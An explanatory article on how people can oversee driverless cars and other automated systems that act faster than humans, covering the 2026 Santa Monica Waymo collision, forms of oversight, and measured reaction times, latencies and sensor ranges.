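# Human oversight of autonomous systems that sense and respond faster than people

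## Reaction time, latency and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of an automated system means watching, advising, limiting or stopping it, or reviewing what it has done, rather than operating it moment by moment. Oversight is hardest when the system senses and responds faster than the people in charge of it. Driverless cars, industrial robots with safety scanners and the automatic protection in power grids can all act in a fraction of the time a person needs. Many such systems also run without rest and can sense in directions and conditions where people cannot. Someone still has to answer for what these systems do, so their designers and inspectors have to decide what a slower person can usefully contribute, and when.

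On the morning of 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and hurried across the road, through the gap between that car and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped in front of it. A driverless Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the collision and mentions one person acting on Waymo's side, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan. After the collision, the agent called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb.

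At 17 mph, the car covers about 25 feet every second. Even with a supervisor in the driver's seat, looking ahead and ready to brake if the car did not, the car would start braking for the girl coming out from behind the Suburban before the supervisor's foot moved.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using what it describes as its peer-reviewed model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both impact speeds are Waymo's own figures; the NTSB's account gives the 17 mph and the braking but no speed at impact. The comparison also assumes that the human driver would have been going 17 mph, though a careful person might have driven more slowly past a school at that hour.

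### From sensing to braking

Before a car slows for a pedestrian, the driver, human or machine, has to sense her, interpret the signal, decide and act. What a person senses depends on where their eyes and attention are. They then have to recognise a moving shape as a child who is not going to stop, choose between braking and swerving, and move a foot from one pedal to another. An automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, goes through the same steps. Its sensors measure the surroundings many times a second, in several directions at once. Software groups the measurements into objects and estimates where each one is heading, a planning program picks a path and a speed, and the system sends a command to the brakes.

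*Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* (2022) measures reaction time the same way for human and automated drivers, from the sensing of a stimulus to the vehicle's change of motion. This time depends on the decision as well as the driver, since easing off the accelerator usually takes less time than easing off and then braking.

Studies define reaction time differently, so a figure means little without its start and end points. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) defines reaction time as the time from detecting a stimulus to starting a response, and response time as the time from detection to completing the response. For oversight, response time is best measured from when a hazard first becomes perceptible to when the person or machine begins to act on it. This includes the time lost before detection, such as when a person is looking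 at the wrong screen.

A machine's sensor-to-actuator latency is the time from a sensor's measurement to the resulting movement of a brake, steering or motor. A machine with a short latency can still respond late. If the software initially misclassifies a child as part of a parked car, the brakes stay off until it corrects the error.

Sensing range is the distance at which a person or sensor can detect an object, though they may need to be closer to recognise what it is. The time budget is the time between the first usable sign of a hazard and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. It depends on speed, distance and whatever blocks the view.

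In Santa Monica, it may already have been too late to avoid hitting the girl when she appeared. According to Waymo, the car braked immediately, but it still hit her. If so, braking could only reduce the force of the impact, and only a decision made earlier, such as setting a lower speed, could have given the car more time. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of one with a 15 mph limit, so the car was within the law. Whoever wrote its rules for school streets at drop-off time could still have chosen a lower speed, without any time pressure. The investigation will need to determine whether that would have prevented the collision.

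The start of the budget is harder to fix than the definition suggests. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on, but real traffic often has no such clear starting point, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out. The paper builds on a proposal to start the clock at the first surprising evidence that the situation calls for a response, and to treat the response as the result of accumulating evidence. Under this proposal, the starting point depends on what the driver expected. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2026), the US regulator of vehicle safety, recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles near the collision. For a driver who took these as a warning, an opening car door might have been enough to start the clock. A late response also doesn't necessarily mean that the driver was slow to react, because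 drivers with plenty of room often delay braking on purpose, which inflates their measured times.

### Oversight and control

Whoever brakes in those moments is driving the car, which is a different job from overseeing it. The word "control" tends to blur the two. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) advises care with the word, partly because saying a driver "does not have control" can suggest that the person has lost all authority over the vehicle. SAE, an association of engineers whose standards set much of the industry's vocabulary, prefers to say that somebody operates the vehicle or performs the driving task.

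In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight by timing and purpose. They describe control as operational, meaning that people build it in beforehand or exercise it while the system runs, in order to prevent failures. Oversight is for detecting failures, correcting them or giving someone a reason to avoid the next one, and it happens largely through policy or after the event. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs some means of control, such as a brake pedal for a supervisor who sees a pedestrian ahead.

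Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line can be seen as overseeing the line or as one component of a larger system that includes it. A broader definition of oversight is more practical for a designer. It includes setting limits and pressing the stop button, and excludes only moment-by-moment operation.

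The broad sense of oversight needs a test of quality, or it will include people who hold the role but cannot oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the term "human overseer" only for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to reduce risk substantially. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, require that people understand the system, can intervene in it and remain traceably responsible for it. They also include time in their definition of meaningful control, which they describe as the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time.

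### Five forms of oversight

A person can first exercise oversight before the system runs, by setting limits on it. For a vehicle, these limits are called the operational design domain and cover the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive. Aircraft autopilots have limits of altitude, speed and weather, and medical infusion pumps have limits of dose. Limits can apply to even the fastest actions. Baum and Laux observe that emergency braking happens too quickly for anyone to correct it in the moment, but a person can still adjust its sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers, then look at how the car behaves and adjust again. This kind of oversight differs from ordinary design because people can revise the settings after seeing the results.

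Limits cover only what somebody foresaw. Manheim and Homewood imagine a car whose safety plan depends on an occupant who can take over in heavy rain. If the owner starts using the car to transport children, the plan fails even though the car has not changed.

Some systems need a person's approval for each action. A car that asks before each lane change, for example, stays in its lane until somebody answers. Baum and Laux call this a gate and distinguish it from a switch, where the system proceeds by default and a person can redirect it. By their definitions, approval is not in itself oversight, because the approver is part of the process and may approve every request without exercising judgment. Even a conscientious approver is useful only for actions that can safely wait. Requiring approval for emergency braking would add the person's response time to the machine's.

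Some systems act unless a person vetoes the action within a fixed period. The person can stop the action, but their approval is not required. If the period is shorter than the person's response time, they cannot use the veto.

The most common switch is a human monitor, someone present who watches the system and must intervene without being prompted. Manheim and Homewood say this works only if the monitor understands what the system is doing and can step in before harm occurs. No one can step in fast enough to correct an engine's fuel injection, so engineers control it with built-in limits instead of a monitor. Where both conditions hold, a monitor who never intervenes can still be doing the job, because they would have corrected a bad action. However, it is hard to tell whether a monitor is paying attention until something goes wrong.

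With advice on request, the system can drive without a watcher and ask a person for help when it meets a difficulty. Driverless fleets use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sends information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The agent in Michigan gave remote assistance by directing a car that had already stopped. Such help depends on the system recognising the difficulty and having something safe to do while it waits for the answer.

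Review after an event cannot change that event but may prevent the next one. NHTSA opened an evaluation of the Santa Monica collision within a week. One round of review may not be enough, as shown by a separate case that Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could slow or stop for school buses displaying flashing red lights or extended stop arms and then pass them. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fleet update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Some of the evidence came from a third party, the school district in Austin, Texas, which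 documented 19 violations. In one of them, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing.

### Supervised and driverless vehicles

The form of oversight a vehicle relies on depends largely on who is supposed to be driving. The usual way to describe this is with SAE's six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the system handles steering, speed or both, while a human driver does the rest and supervises throughout. From Level 3 upward the system performs the whole driving task, and the term ADS applies only to these levels.

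A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing a takeover request. A Level 4 system does not need one. If a fault prevents it from continuing or it reaches its operating limits, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, for instance on the hard shoulder. A Level 5 system is not restricted to particular operating limits. Waymo classes the Santa Monica car as Level 4.

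The levels record what the manufacturer intends, so an inspector should not treat them as evidence of what people do. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person ready to take over. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises every mile, although that driver is in practice a human monitor. A Level 0 car can also have automatic emergency braking that acts before the driver does. The scale leaves this feature out because, SAE International explains, it intervenes only momentarily and does not take over the driver's role.

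The same standard also uses a division of driving, taken from the psychologist J. A. Michon, that is more useful than the level for deciding where a person fits. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to travel. Tactical effort covers manoeuvres such as overtaking and choosing a speed. Operational effort is the split-second correction of steering and brakes. A vehicle makes all three sorts of decision on a single trip, with anywhere from hours to less than a second available for them. Liu and Xu write that autonomous systems outpace human reaction and so make direct supervision impossible. That claim is too sweeping, because it holds for operational decisions but seldom for strategic ones.

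Whether a person has time to improve the outcome therefore has to be judged separately for each decision. Having time to act is not enough, since a hurried person can also make matters worse. Nobody watching could have helped in time when the girl ran out in Santa Monica. In the school bus cases there was often enough time, because a car stopped behind flashing red lights can wait while a person looks through its cameras and confirms that the children have crossed. But the car has to request help first, and a system that has misread the bus may not detect any need for it.

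## Measuring how fast people and machines respond

A moving car covers ground while its driver, human or machine, is still working out what to do. Its stopping distance d is the distance it travels before the brakes act plus the distance it travels under braking:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the response time in seconds and a is the deceleration. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...* (Weng and Yun, 2026) uses the same formula for automated cars, replacing t with the delay from sensing to actuation.

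A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs about 14 m to stop once it starts braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. This distance is the same whoever is driving. A 0.3 s response adds 4 m, so the car stops in about 18 m. A 1.5 s response adds 21 m, so it stops in about 35 m. If an object lies 25 m ahead, the car with the 0.3 s response stops 7 m short of it. With the 1.5 s response, the car is only 4 m from the object when the brakes come on, and hits it at about 42 km/h.

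| Response time | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Speed on reaching an object 25 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 18 m | stops 7 m short |
| 0.8 s | 25 m | stops just short |
| 1.0 s | 28 m | 22 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 35 m | 42 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 49 m | 50 km/h |

In this example, any response under about 0.8 s avoids the object, while with a response slower than 1.8 s the car reaches the object before the brakes begin to slow it. Most measured human braking times fall between those two values. Ways of measuring the response that differ by a few tenths of a second can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a driver could have stopped.

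### How quickly drivers brake

Drivers respond faster when they expect a signal. In *Drivers' Brake Reaction Times* (1971), Johansson and Rumar told 321 drivers that they would hear a horn somewhere in the next 10 km and should touch the brake when they did. The median reaction time was 0.66 s, and individual times ranged from 0.3 to 2.0 s. Johansson and Rumar also tested a handful of drivers both with and without a warning, and found that surprise lengthened the response by a factor of about 1.35. Applying that factor to the whole group gave an estimated median of 0.9 s without a warning, with a quarter of drivers above 1.2 s. The correction is the weak part of this estimate because it applies results from very few people to several hundred.

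Olson and Sivak (1986), in *Perception-Response Time to Unexpected Roadway Hazards*, measured how quickly drivers responded to an unexpected piece of foam rubber in their lane as they came over the crest of a hill. About 95% responded within 1.6 s. This is fairly quick, but the obstacle was in plain view on a road with little else to look at.

Green (2000) reviewed this literature in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* and sorted the results by how much the driver expected the signal. A driver who knows that a signal is coming, and what it will be, brakes in about 0.70 to 0.75 s, including about 0.2 s to move the foot. The typical time is about 1.25 s for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 s when something suddenly moves into the car's path. Many drivers take longer than these typical times.

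Much shorter reaction times are also reported, usually for simpler tasks. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the reaction time of people driving a car at 600 to 700 ms. It also cites an experiment in which elite racing drivers pressed a button about 330 ms after a visual signal, compared with 370 ms for other participants. At 50 km/h, a car travels about half a metre in that 40 ms difference. Pressing a button also leaves out most of the steps that make a driver slow. Somebody who has to take back control from an automated system may need several seconds.

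Road engineers deliberately allow a longer response time. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, whose standards guide US road design, allows 2.5 s, made up of 1.5 s to perceive the hazard and 1.0 s to react. This covers roughly 90% of drivers in simple to moderately complex situations. The standard also assumes gentle braking, at 3.4 m/s², so a driver at 50 km/h needs to see about 63 m ahead, compared with 35 m in the example above. The UK Highway Code allows only about 0.67 s, based on the 9 m of thinking distance included in its 23 m stopping distance from 30 mph.

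Both values are reasonable for their purposes. An engineer deciding how far drivers must be able to see round a bend needs a response time that nearly everyone can beat, whereas 0.67 s describes an alert driver who is ready to brake. Someone designing a supervisor's job should start closer to the engineer's figure, because a supervisor who has watched an automated car behave well for an hour is less ready to respond than a driver waiting for a horn.

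### Choosing when to start the clock

It was clear when to start timing in the tests with the horn and the foam rubber. On an ordinary street, a pedestrian may be visible on the pavement for several seconds before doing anything that requires braking, so timing drivers from when the pedestrian first becomes visible would make them all seem slow.

The proposal to start the clock at the first surprising evidence needs some way of measuring surprise. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, three Waymo researchers use a model trained on recorded traffic to predict where a road user will be, as a spread of probabilities over positions. They then compare the prediction with what happened. One of their measures, called surprisal, is

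S = −log P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the model had given to the observed position x. The less likely the position, the higher the surprise. Another measure compares two predictions about the same future moment, one made earlier and one made now, and registers only outcomes that have become more likely after seeming unlikely.

The researchers tried these measures on two recorded events, a car cutting in front of a neighbouring car and a car braking abruptly during a right turn. They also varied how far back the earlier prediction was made. A longer gap between the two predictions made the peak of surprise higher and made it begin sooner. So even with a formula, somebody has to choose this gap, and the choice changes when the response time starts. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 m in half a second, so a shift of that size matters. Anyone who builds a model of a competent driver as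 a benchmark has to make the same choice.

The end of the measurement also varies. A driver's braking time usually ends when the foot reaches the pedal. Published figures for automated cars often run from a camera exposure to when the planning software produces a path, which leaves out the wait before the exposure and everything after the plan. If the two measurements start and end at different events, the difference between them has no clear meaning.

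### Where a machine's time goes

An automated car must record its surroundings before it can respond to them. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production computer with cameras on a 33 ms cycle and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, on a 50 ms cycle. A child who appears just after one camera exposure is not captured until the next. The software then moves the data between its programs and plans a path, a motion controller turns the path into commands, and the brakes build up force.

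Saito and colleagues at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda measured the middle of this chain. Their computer took an average of 296 ms (standard deviation 15 ms) from camera exposure to planner output, against a design budget of 350 ms. The budget excludes sensor capture and motion control, which have separate allowances.

Moving data between programs can take longer than analysing it. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) timed a full-size driverless vehicle with seven cameras and a lidar, running the open-source driving software Autoware. It took a mean of 522 ms to get from perception to decision, and 369 ms of that was data transport. Each program on this vehicle converts its output into a standard message format, and the next one copies the message and converts it back. These steps are slow because the data include high-resolution images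 and lidar scans of more than 100,000 points.

| Stage | Mean | Data transport within the mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 76 ms | 158 ms |
| Locating the vehicle | 31 ms | 12 ms | 91 ms |
| Perception | 281 ms | 169 ms | 521 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 112 ms | 267 ms |
| Total | 522 ms | 369 ms | 1,037 ms |

Planning took only about 7 ms on average, so a faster planning algorithm would have helped this vehicle very little. He and Shi instead let programs read sensor data from shared memory in the form they use. They estimate this would cut the mean to 290 ms and save 4.1 m of travel at 40 mph. However, they replaced the transport on the vehicle only in the part that works out the vehicle's position, so the 290 ms figure relies largely on projections for the other parts.

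Neither team included the time brakes take to build up force, which matters as much for a human driver as for a computer. If deceleration builds up evenly over 0.2 s, for instance, the car goes about as far as it would if full braking had started 0.1 s later, which adds about 1.4 m at 50 km/h. Adding this 0.1 s to Saito and colleagues' mean gives roughly 0.4 s, not counting motion control or the wait for the next camera frame.

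Amaritei and colleagues report a similar figure for a much easier task, driving a student racing car. The software that Oxford Brookes University's team ran in a 2025 driverless competition took 277 ms from end to end. It has to find coloured cones marking out a track, and the competition's shared vehicles reach only about 30 km/h. They conclude that the system beats the tested reaction times of racing drivers. This is true of the button-press times they cite, but they caution that human reaction time and computing latency may not be equivalent. An experienced racing driver who anticipates what will happen next is correcting a prediction, which is a different task from responding to a light.

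### Slow cycles and missed deadlines

A child may run out during a cycle that is much slower than average. He and Shi report a 95th percentile latency of 789 ms for the whole chain, a 99th percentile of 1,037 ms and a maximum of 1,418 ms. In the 25 m example, the car stops after 21 m at the mean latency, but hits the object at about 24 km/h at 1,037 ms and about 39 km/h at 1,418 ms. These figures exclude sensor capture and brake build-up, which would increase the stopping distance and impact speeds.

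Those high values need some care because each total in He and Shi's results, including the percentiles and the maximum, is the sum of the figures for the four stages. A cycle of 1,418 ms would need all four stages to be at their slowest in the same cycle. That could happen if one cause, such as a crowded scene, slowed them all, but the results don't show whether it did. The perception figures also contain an error, since the 99th percentile, 521 ms, is higher than the maximum, 515 ms. The vehicle clearly had a long tail of slow cycles, but how often it took more than a second is much less certain.

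Saito and colleagues found far less variation, but they measured it in what they call "stationary and defined scenarios". They say it could grow with the number of objects and lanes in view, and they give no strict upper bound. In their earlier design, the program that merged results from several perception systems ran on a fixed 100 ms cycle and waited for all of them, so one late result could delay the output by a full cycle. The newer design labels data with the time of the camera's exposure and merges matching data as soon as they arrive. It depends on keeping the cameras and lidar synchronised. When the team ran it without synchronisation, some programs overran their allotted time and others stopped before finishing.

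Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain why a single latency figure cannot show whether an autonomous driving system is fast enough. Running time depends on the number of objects, the density of the lidar points, the state of the hardware and the processor's other work. Designing for the average is unsafe. A fixed theoretical worst case tends to be too pessimistic to be of much use, while the longest time measured so far, plus a margin, may still be too short. Yano and Azumi favour stating the probability that the latency will exceed a given value.

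Even then, they write, designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines. The car must detect during a cycle that it is about to run late, and it needs an emergency manoeuvre that works even when the normal software is failing. An inspector should therefore ask what the car does when a result comes too late, and should also ask for latency measurements from the busiest scenes within the operating limits, since a crowded street gives the software more to process and is also a likely place for someone to step out.

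### Adding delay in simulation

Researchers can measure how much latency a driving system tolerates by adding delays. Weng and Yun did this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with neural networks that turn camera images straight into steering, throttle and brake commands. They ran each configuration 12 times, over four routes with three traffic densities. With delays of up to 100 ms, at least 11 of each configuration's 12 runs reached the end of the route, and no more than 3 had a collision. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms. At 200 ms, no configuration finished more than one run, and at least 10 of the 12 had collisions.

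In a larger experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, found that the collapse occurred at a longer delay. They tested one driving system on 220 simulated routes, running each route three times at every delay.

| Added delay | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed (of 660) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

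The first row is idealised, because the simulation pauses while the system decides. At 500 ms, the system still finished one route in six, whereas Weng and Yun's networks had almost entirely failed at 200 ms. The latency limit for an automated car therefore depends on its software and the routes it drives.

In both experiments, the system also made fewer decisions as the delay grew. At 1,000 ms, Wang and colleagues' system decided only once a second, and the simulated car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings between decisions. A car with its steering fixed for a second in a bend will leave the lane however good its next decision is. Separating the effect of the delay from the effect of less frequent decisions would require testing the same delays at a constant decision rate.

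The production computer has a latency of 296 ms, well past the point where Weng and Yun's networks collapsed, yet Saito and colleagues report running it on a real vehicle. Its planner issues a path covering the next five seconds, so the motion controller has something to follow until the next plan arrives. Similarly, a driver who needs more than a second to respond to a surprise can still keep to the lane, because ordinary steering relies on looking ahead. The simulations are good evidence that stale commands are dangerous in a system without that kind of buffer, but they don't establish how quickly a car has to brake for a pedestrian.

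### When the machine is not faster

The production computer responds in 296 ms, much faster than the 1.5 s a surprised driver takes, even with time added for the brakes. Other designs can be slow enough to lose this advantage.

Large models can erase a machine's speed advantage over people. Several recent driving systems use large neural networks that predict how a scene will develop or combine images with language. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, many of these took between about 340 ms and 2.5 s for each decision. The times come from different processors, so they don't rank the methods fairly. Road engineers allow 2.5 s for a slow human driver to respond, and a car at 50 km/h covers 35 m in that time. Some other planners in the same comparisons needed only 70 to 80 ms, so the delay results from design choices.

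Wang and colleagues' own system splits the work between two processors. A large model updates its understanding of the scene in the background, and each update takes about 940 ms. A smaller model combines the latest finished update with current camera images and decides in about 110 ms. The background information is between 1.0 and 1.9 s old when the system uses it, so only the current images can reveal a child who has just appeared. When the researchers withheld the processed current images from the smaller model, its success in emergency-braking scenarios fell from 88% to 62%. An inspector of a system like this needs to know the age of each kind of information as well as the time per decision.

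Faster processing can also reduce accuracy. Weng and Yun found that shrinking the camera image, which shortens processing, increased their networks' red-light violations because a traffic light fills only a small part of the picture. They then used the full image near lights and the smaller one elsewhere. In the comparison with the longer time limit, violations fell from 42 to 15. This method relied on knowing where the lights were, which a real car could get from a map, but a map would not show where pedestrians are.

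Driving well also takes more than a quick response. At the Formula Student Germany competition in 2019, the three best driverless cars took 70% longer on average than the three best human-driven ones to complete a circle on a figure-of-eight course. Amaritei and colleagues report that the gap had shrunk to 6.6% by 2025.

Lastly, designers often want a detection to persist before the car brakes hard, because a false alarm at speed can cause a rear-end crash. On a computer that works in 100 ms cycles, waiting for a third consecutive detection adds 200 ms. That would increase the production computer's response time from about 0.3 s to 0.5 s.

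The wait was much longer in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car first detected her 5.6 s before the impact but repeatedly changed its classification of what she was. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 s before the impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second at that point, while the software checked the hazard or the person in the driver's seat took over. The car therefore took 5.4 s to respond after first detecting her, but only one second after recognising the danger, which was nearly all the time left.

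## Comparing how far people and machines can sense

A heavy truck at 105 km/h covers about 29 m per second. If a car has broken down in its lane, the time left to respond depends on how far away the truck's driver, human or machine, can detect the car and tell that it is stationary. At that speed, a quicker response saves a few tens of metres, while a longer sensing range can add hundreds.

### Eyes, cameras, lidar and radar

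An eye and an ordinary camera both need light from the sun, street lamps or headlamps. Lidar and radar work in complete darkness because they send out laser light and radio waves, respectively, and measure the reflections. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so it can show a pedestrian on an unlit road beyond the headlamps' range, though the picture loses contrast when the road is about as warm as the person.

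Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, compared the eyesight of an alert driver with the main sensors on automated cars of the time.

| | Range | Horizontal field of view | Finest angle resolved | Detecting objects | Classifying objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | at least 1,000 m by day, 75 m under low beams | 120° | 0.02° | good | good |
| Camera | 100 to 150 m | 45° to 90° | varies | fair | good |
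| Lidar | 200 m | up to 360° | 0.1° | good | fair |
| Radar | 250 m | 15° to 90° | 0.5° to 5° | good | poor |

The machine ranges are typical values for 2017, and some newer sensors reach further. A camera's range also depends on its lens, since a narrower view shows distant objects in more detail.

The 120° is the field that both eyes cover together. Only the central few degrees are sharp, so drivers have to keep moving their eyes and can miss things while looking elsewhere. An automated car can sense in every direction at once, but its sensors don't all reach equally far. In one of Schoettle's examples, two cars approach a junction at right angles, each at 65 km/h. A human driver who looks the right way can see the other car for the full 7 s before the collision. The automated car's lidar detects it just under 6 s before, and the other car may stay outside the camera's view throughout.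 The automated car's faster response makes up for the later detection, so the human and the automated car each have about 4 s to spare.

Machines are much better than people at measuring distance and speed. A person judges the speed of an approaching car largely by how quickly it grows in view, and a distant car hardly grows at all. Radar measures speed directly from the change in frequency of its echo. In *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), Aurora, a US company that runs driverless trucks, claims that its lidar does the same and has a range of more than 450 m. Both sensors directly measure only the speed at which something moves towards or away from them. A pedestrian walking straight across the road produces almost no speed reading, so the software has to work out their movement from successive positions.

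### Detecting, recognising and predicting

Recognising an object takes more detail than detecting that something is there. At 200 m, a lidar that resolves 0.1° takes measurements about 35 cm apart, so only one or two fall across the width of a pedestrian. At 250 m, a radar that resolves 0.5° can separate two side-by-side objects only if they are more than about 2 m apart.

At 1,000 m, the limit of their range, eyes also can't make out detail finer than about 35 cm across. A driver may notice a pedestrian that far off, but will have to come much closer to tell the pedestrian from a signpost. Schoettle's 1,000 m is therefore a poor guide to how far away a driver can recognise anything small.

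How much a system must recognise depends on the decision it is making. To brake for an obstacle, it needs to detect that the object is solid and in the way, but it does not need to identify it. Aurora claims that its trucks handle unfamiliar objects this way, with a separate program that uses an object's size, likely material and movement to estimate whether the truck must avoid it. The company says one truck steered round a burnt-out trailer near El Paso that was unlike anything in its training data. The software can also identify a tumbleweed as soft enough to drive over. Aurora chose these examples, and they do not show how often the program is wrong.

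A system can also recognise an object and misjudge what will happen next, as Waymo's cars did when they stopped for school buses and then drove past them. Schoettle considers people better at this, because experienced drivers are reasonably good at anticipating what others will do and cope better with ambiguous scenes. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it. Driving software has improved greatly since 2017, so an inspector should test this ability in the system at hand rather than assume people still have the advantage.

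### Darkness, glare, rain and fog

At night a driver's range falls from 1,000 m to 75 m for an unlit pedestrian, while the range of lidar and radar stays the same. Low sun can dazzle both eyes and cameras. Fog separates the sensors in a different way, because its effect depends on the size of the droplets. According to *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving data, fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. The waves of a 77 GHz car radar are about 4 mm long, so the droplets hardly weaken them. Lidar uses light with a wavelength of about one thousandth of a millimetre, which the droplets scatter strongly. The power P that returns from an object falls with its distance R:

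P ∝ e^(−2αR)

Here α measures how strongly the fog weakens the light per metre, and the factor of 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice. Dense fog can also reflect enough light to produce a false return close to the sensor, which hides the real object behind it.

In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) used two recordings from a real vehicle in heavy fog to estimate the fog's extinction coefficient (α) at 0.21 to 0.22 per metre and the lidar's maximum detection range at 17 to 19 m. At that α, an object 9 m away returns about 2% of the light it would return in clear air, and one 18 m away returns about 0.05%, so a more powerful laser would add little range. A standard formula for visibility in fog predicts that a person could see about 18 m in the same conditions.

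Lighter fog and rain impair sensing less, but the effect varies from one sensor to another. In a road test with rain of 10 to 40 mm an hour and fog that cut visibility to between 150 and 50 m, *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* (2023) found that lidar detected objects less well as the weather worsened and distance grew. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2022) compared three lidars in fog. One began to register the fog as objects when visibility dropped below 2,500 m and another below 800 m, while the third produced almost no such false detections. An inspector therefore needs test results for the specific lidar model on the vehicle.

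*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of sensors and software for automated vehicles, rates radar very good in bad weather and both cameras and lidar poor. But radar is also the worst sensor for identifying objects. A truck that can follow the vehicle ahead by radar through thick dust may still be unable to recognise a person standing on the road.

### Objects hidden from view

Eyes, cameras and lidar all need a clear line of sight, and in practice so does radar. Schoettle's diagrams show that just two other vehicles, one ahead and one alongside, can hide large areas from every sensor on an automated car. People have a small advantage because they can sometimes see through the windows of the car next to them. Trucks also have an advantage because their sensors sit higher and can see over cars.

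Radio links between vehicles can avoid the problem and have a range of about 500 m in Schoettle's comparison. However, they detect only road users who carry a transmitter, so they would miss a child, a deer or a load that has fallen off a lorry.

When something hidden emerges, as in Santa Monica, the outcome depends largely on how fast the vehicle is already going. At the braking rate used earlier, 7 m/s², a machine that responds in 0.3 s can stop within 10 m from speeds up to about 36 km/h. A person who takes 1.5 s to respond can stop within that distance only from speeds up to about 19 km/h.

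### Turning range into a speed limit

A vehicle's stopping distance must not exceed the distance at which its driver reliably recognises the relevant object. Working the stopping-distance formula backwards gives the highest safe speed:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)

D is the recognition distance, a is the deceleration and t is the time before the brakes take full effect.

This example assumes a loaded truck that brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. A designer should replace these values with measurements for the actual truck, load and tyres. The wet value is half the dry one, the same ratio that Schoettle uses for cars. The example also assumes that the truck's air brakes need half a second to build up force. US road engineers allow 2.5 s for a person to react, so t is 3 s for a person. Schoettle estimates 0.5 s for an automated car in good conditions, so t is 1 s for a machine.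 He based that estimate on conversations with people familiar with such cars, for lack of published measurements.

| Recognition distance | Person, dry road | Person, wet road | Machine, dry road | Machine, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m (heavy fog) | 18 km/h | 17 km/h | 34 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 75 m (eyes, low beams) | 58 km/h | 48 km/h | 82 km/h | 61 km/h |
| 200 m (typical lidar in 2017) | 116 km/h | 90 km/h | 144 km/h | 105 km/h |
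| 300 m | 150 km/h | 115 km/h | 180 km/h | 131 km/h |

From 105 km/h, the truck with a human driver needs about 173 m to stop on a dry road and 258 m on a wet one. By day, on a straight road, the driver can recognise a stopped car from further away than either distance, so eyesight doesn't limit the safe speed. Eyesight does limit it under low-beam headlamps, because a driver may first see an unlit pedestrian at 75 m. The truck covers 87.5 m before the brakes take effect, so it would reach the pedestrian at the full 105 km/h.

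Faster responses cannot make up for this. Braking from 105 km/h takes 85 m, so even a driver and brakes with no delay could not stop within 75 m. The machine in the table would hit the pedestrian at about 71 km/h. To drive safely at 105 km/h in the dark, it has to recognise people well beyond the reach of the headlamps, at least 114 m away on a dry road and 199 m on a wet one.

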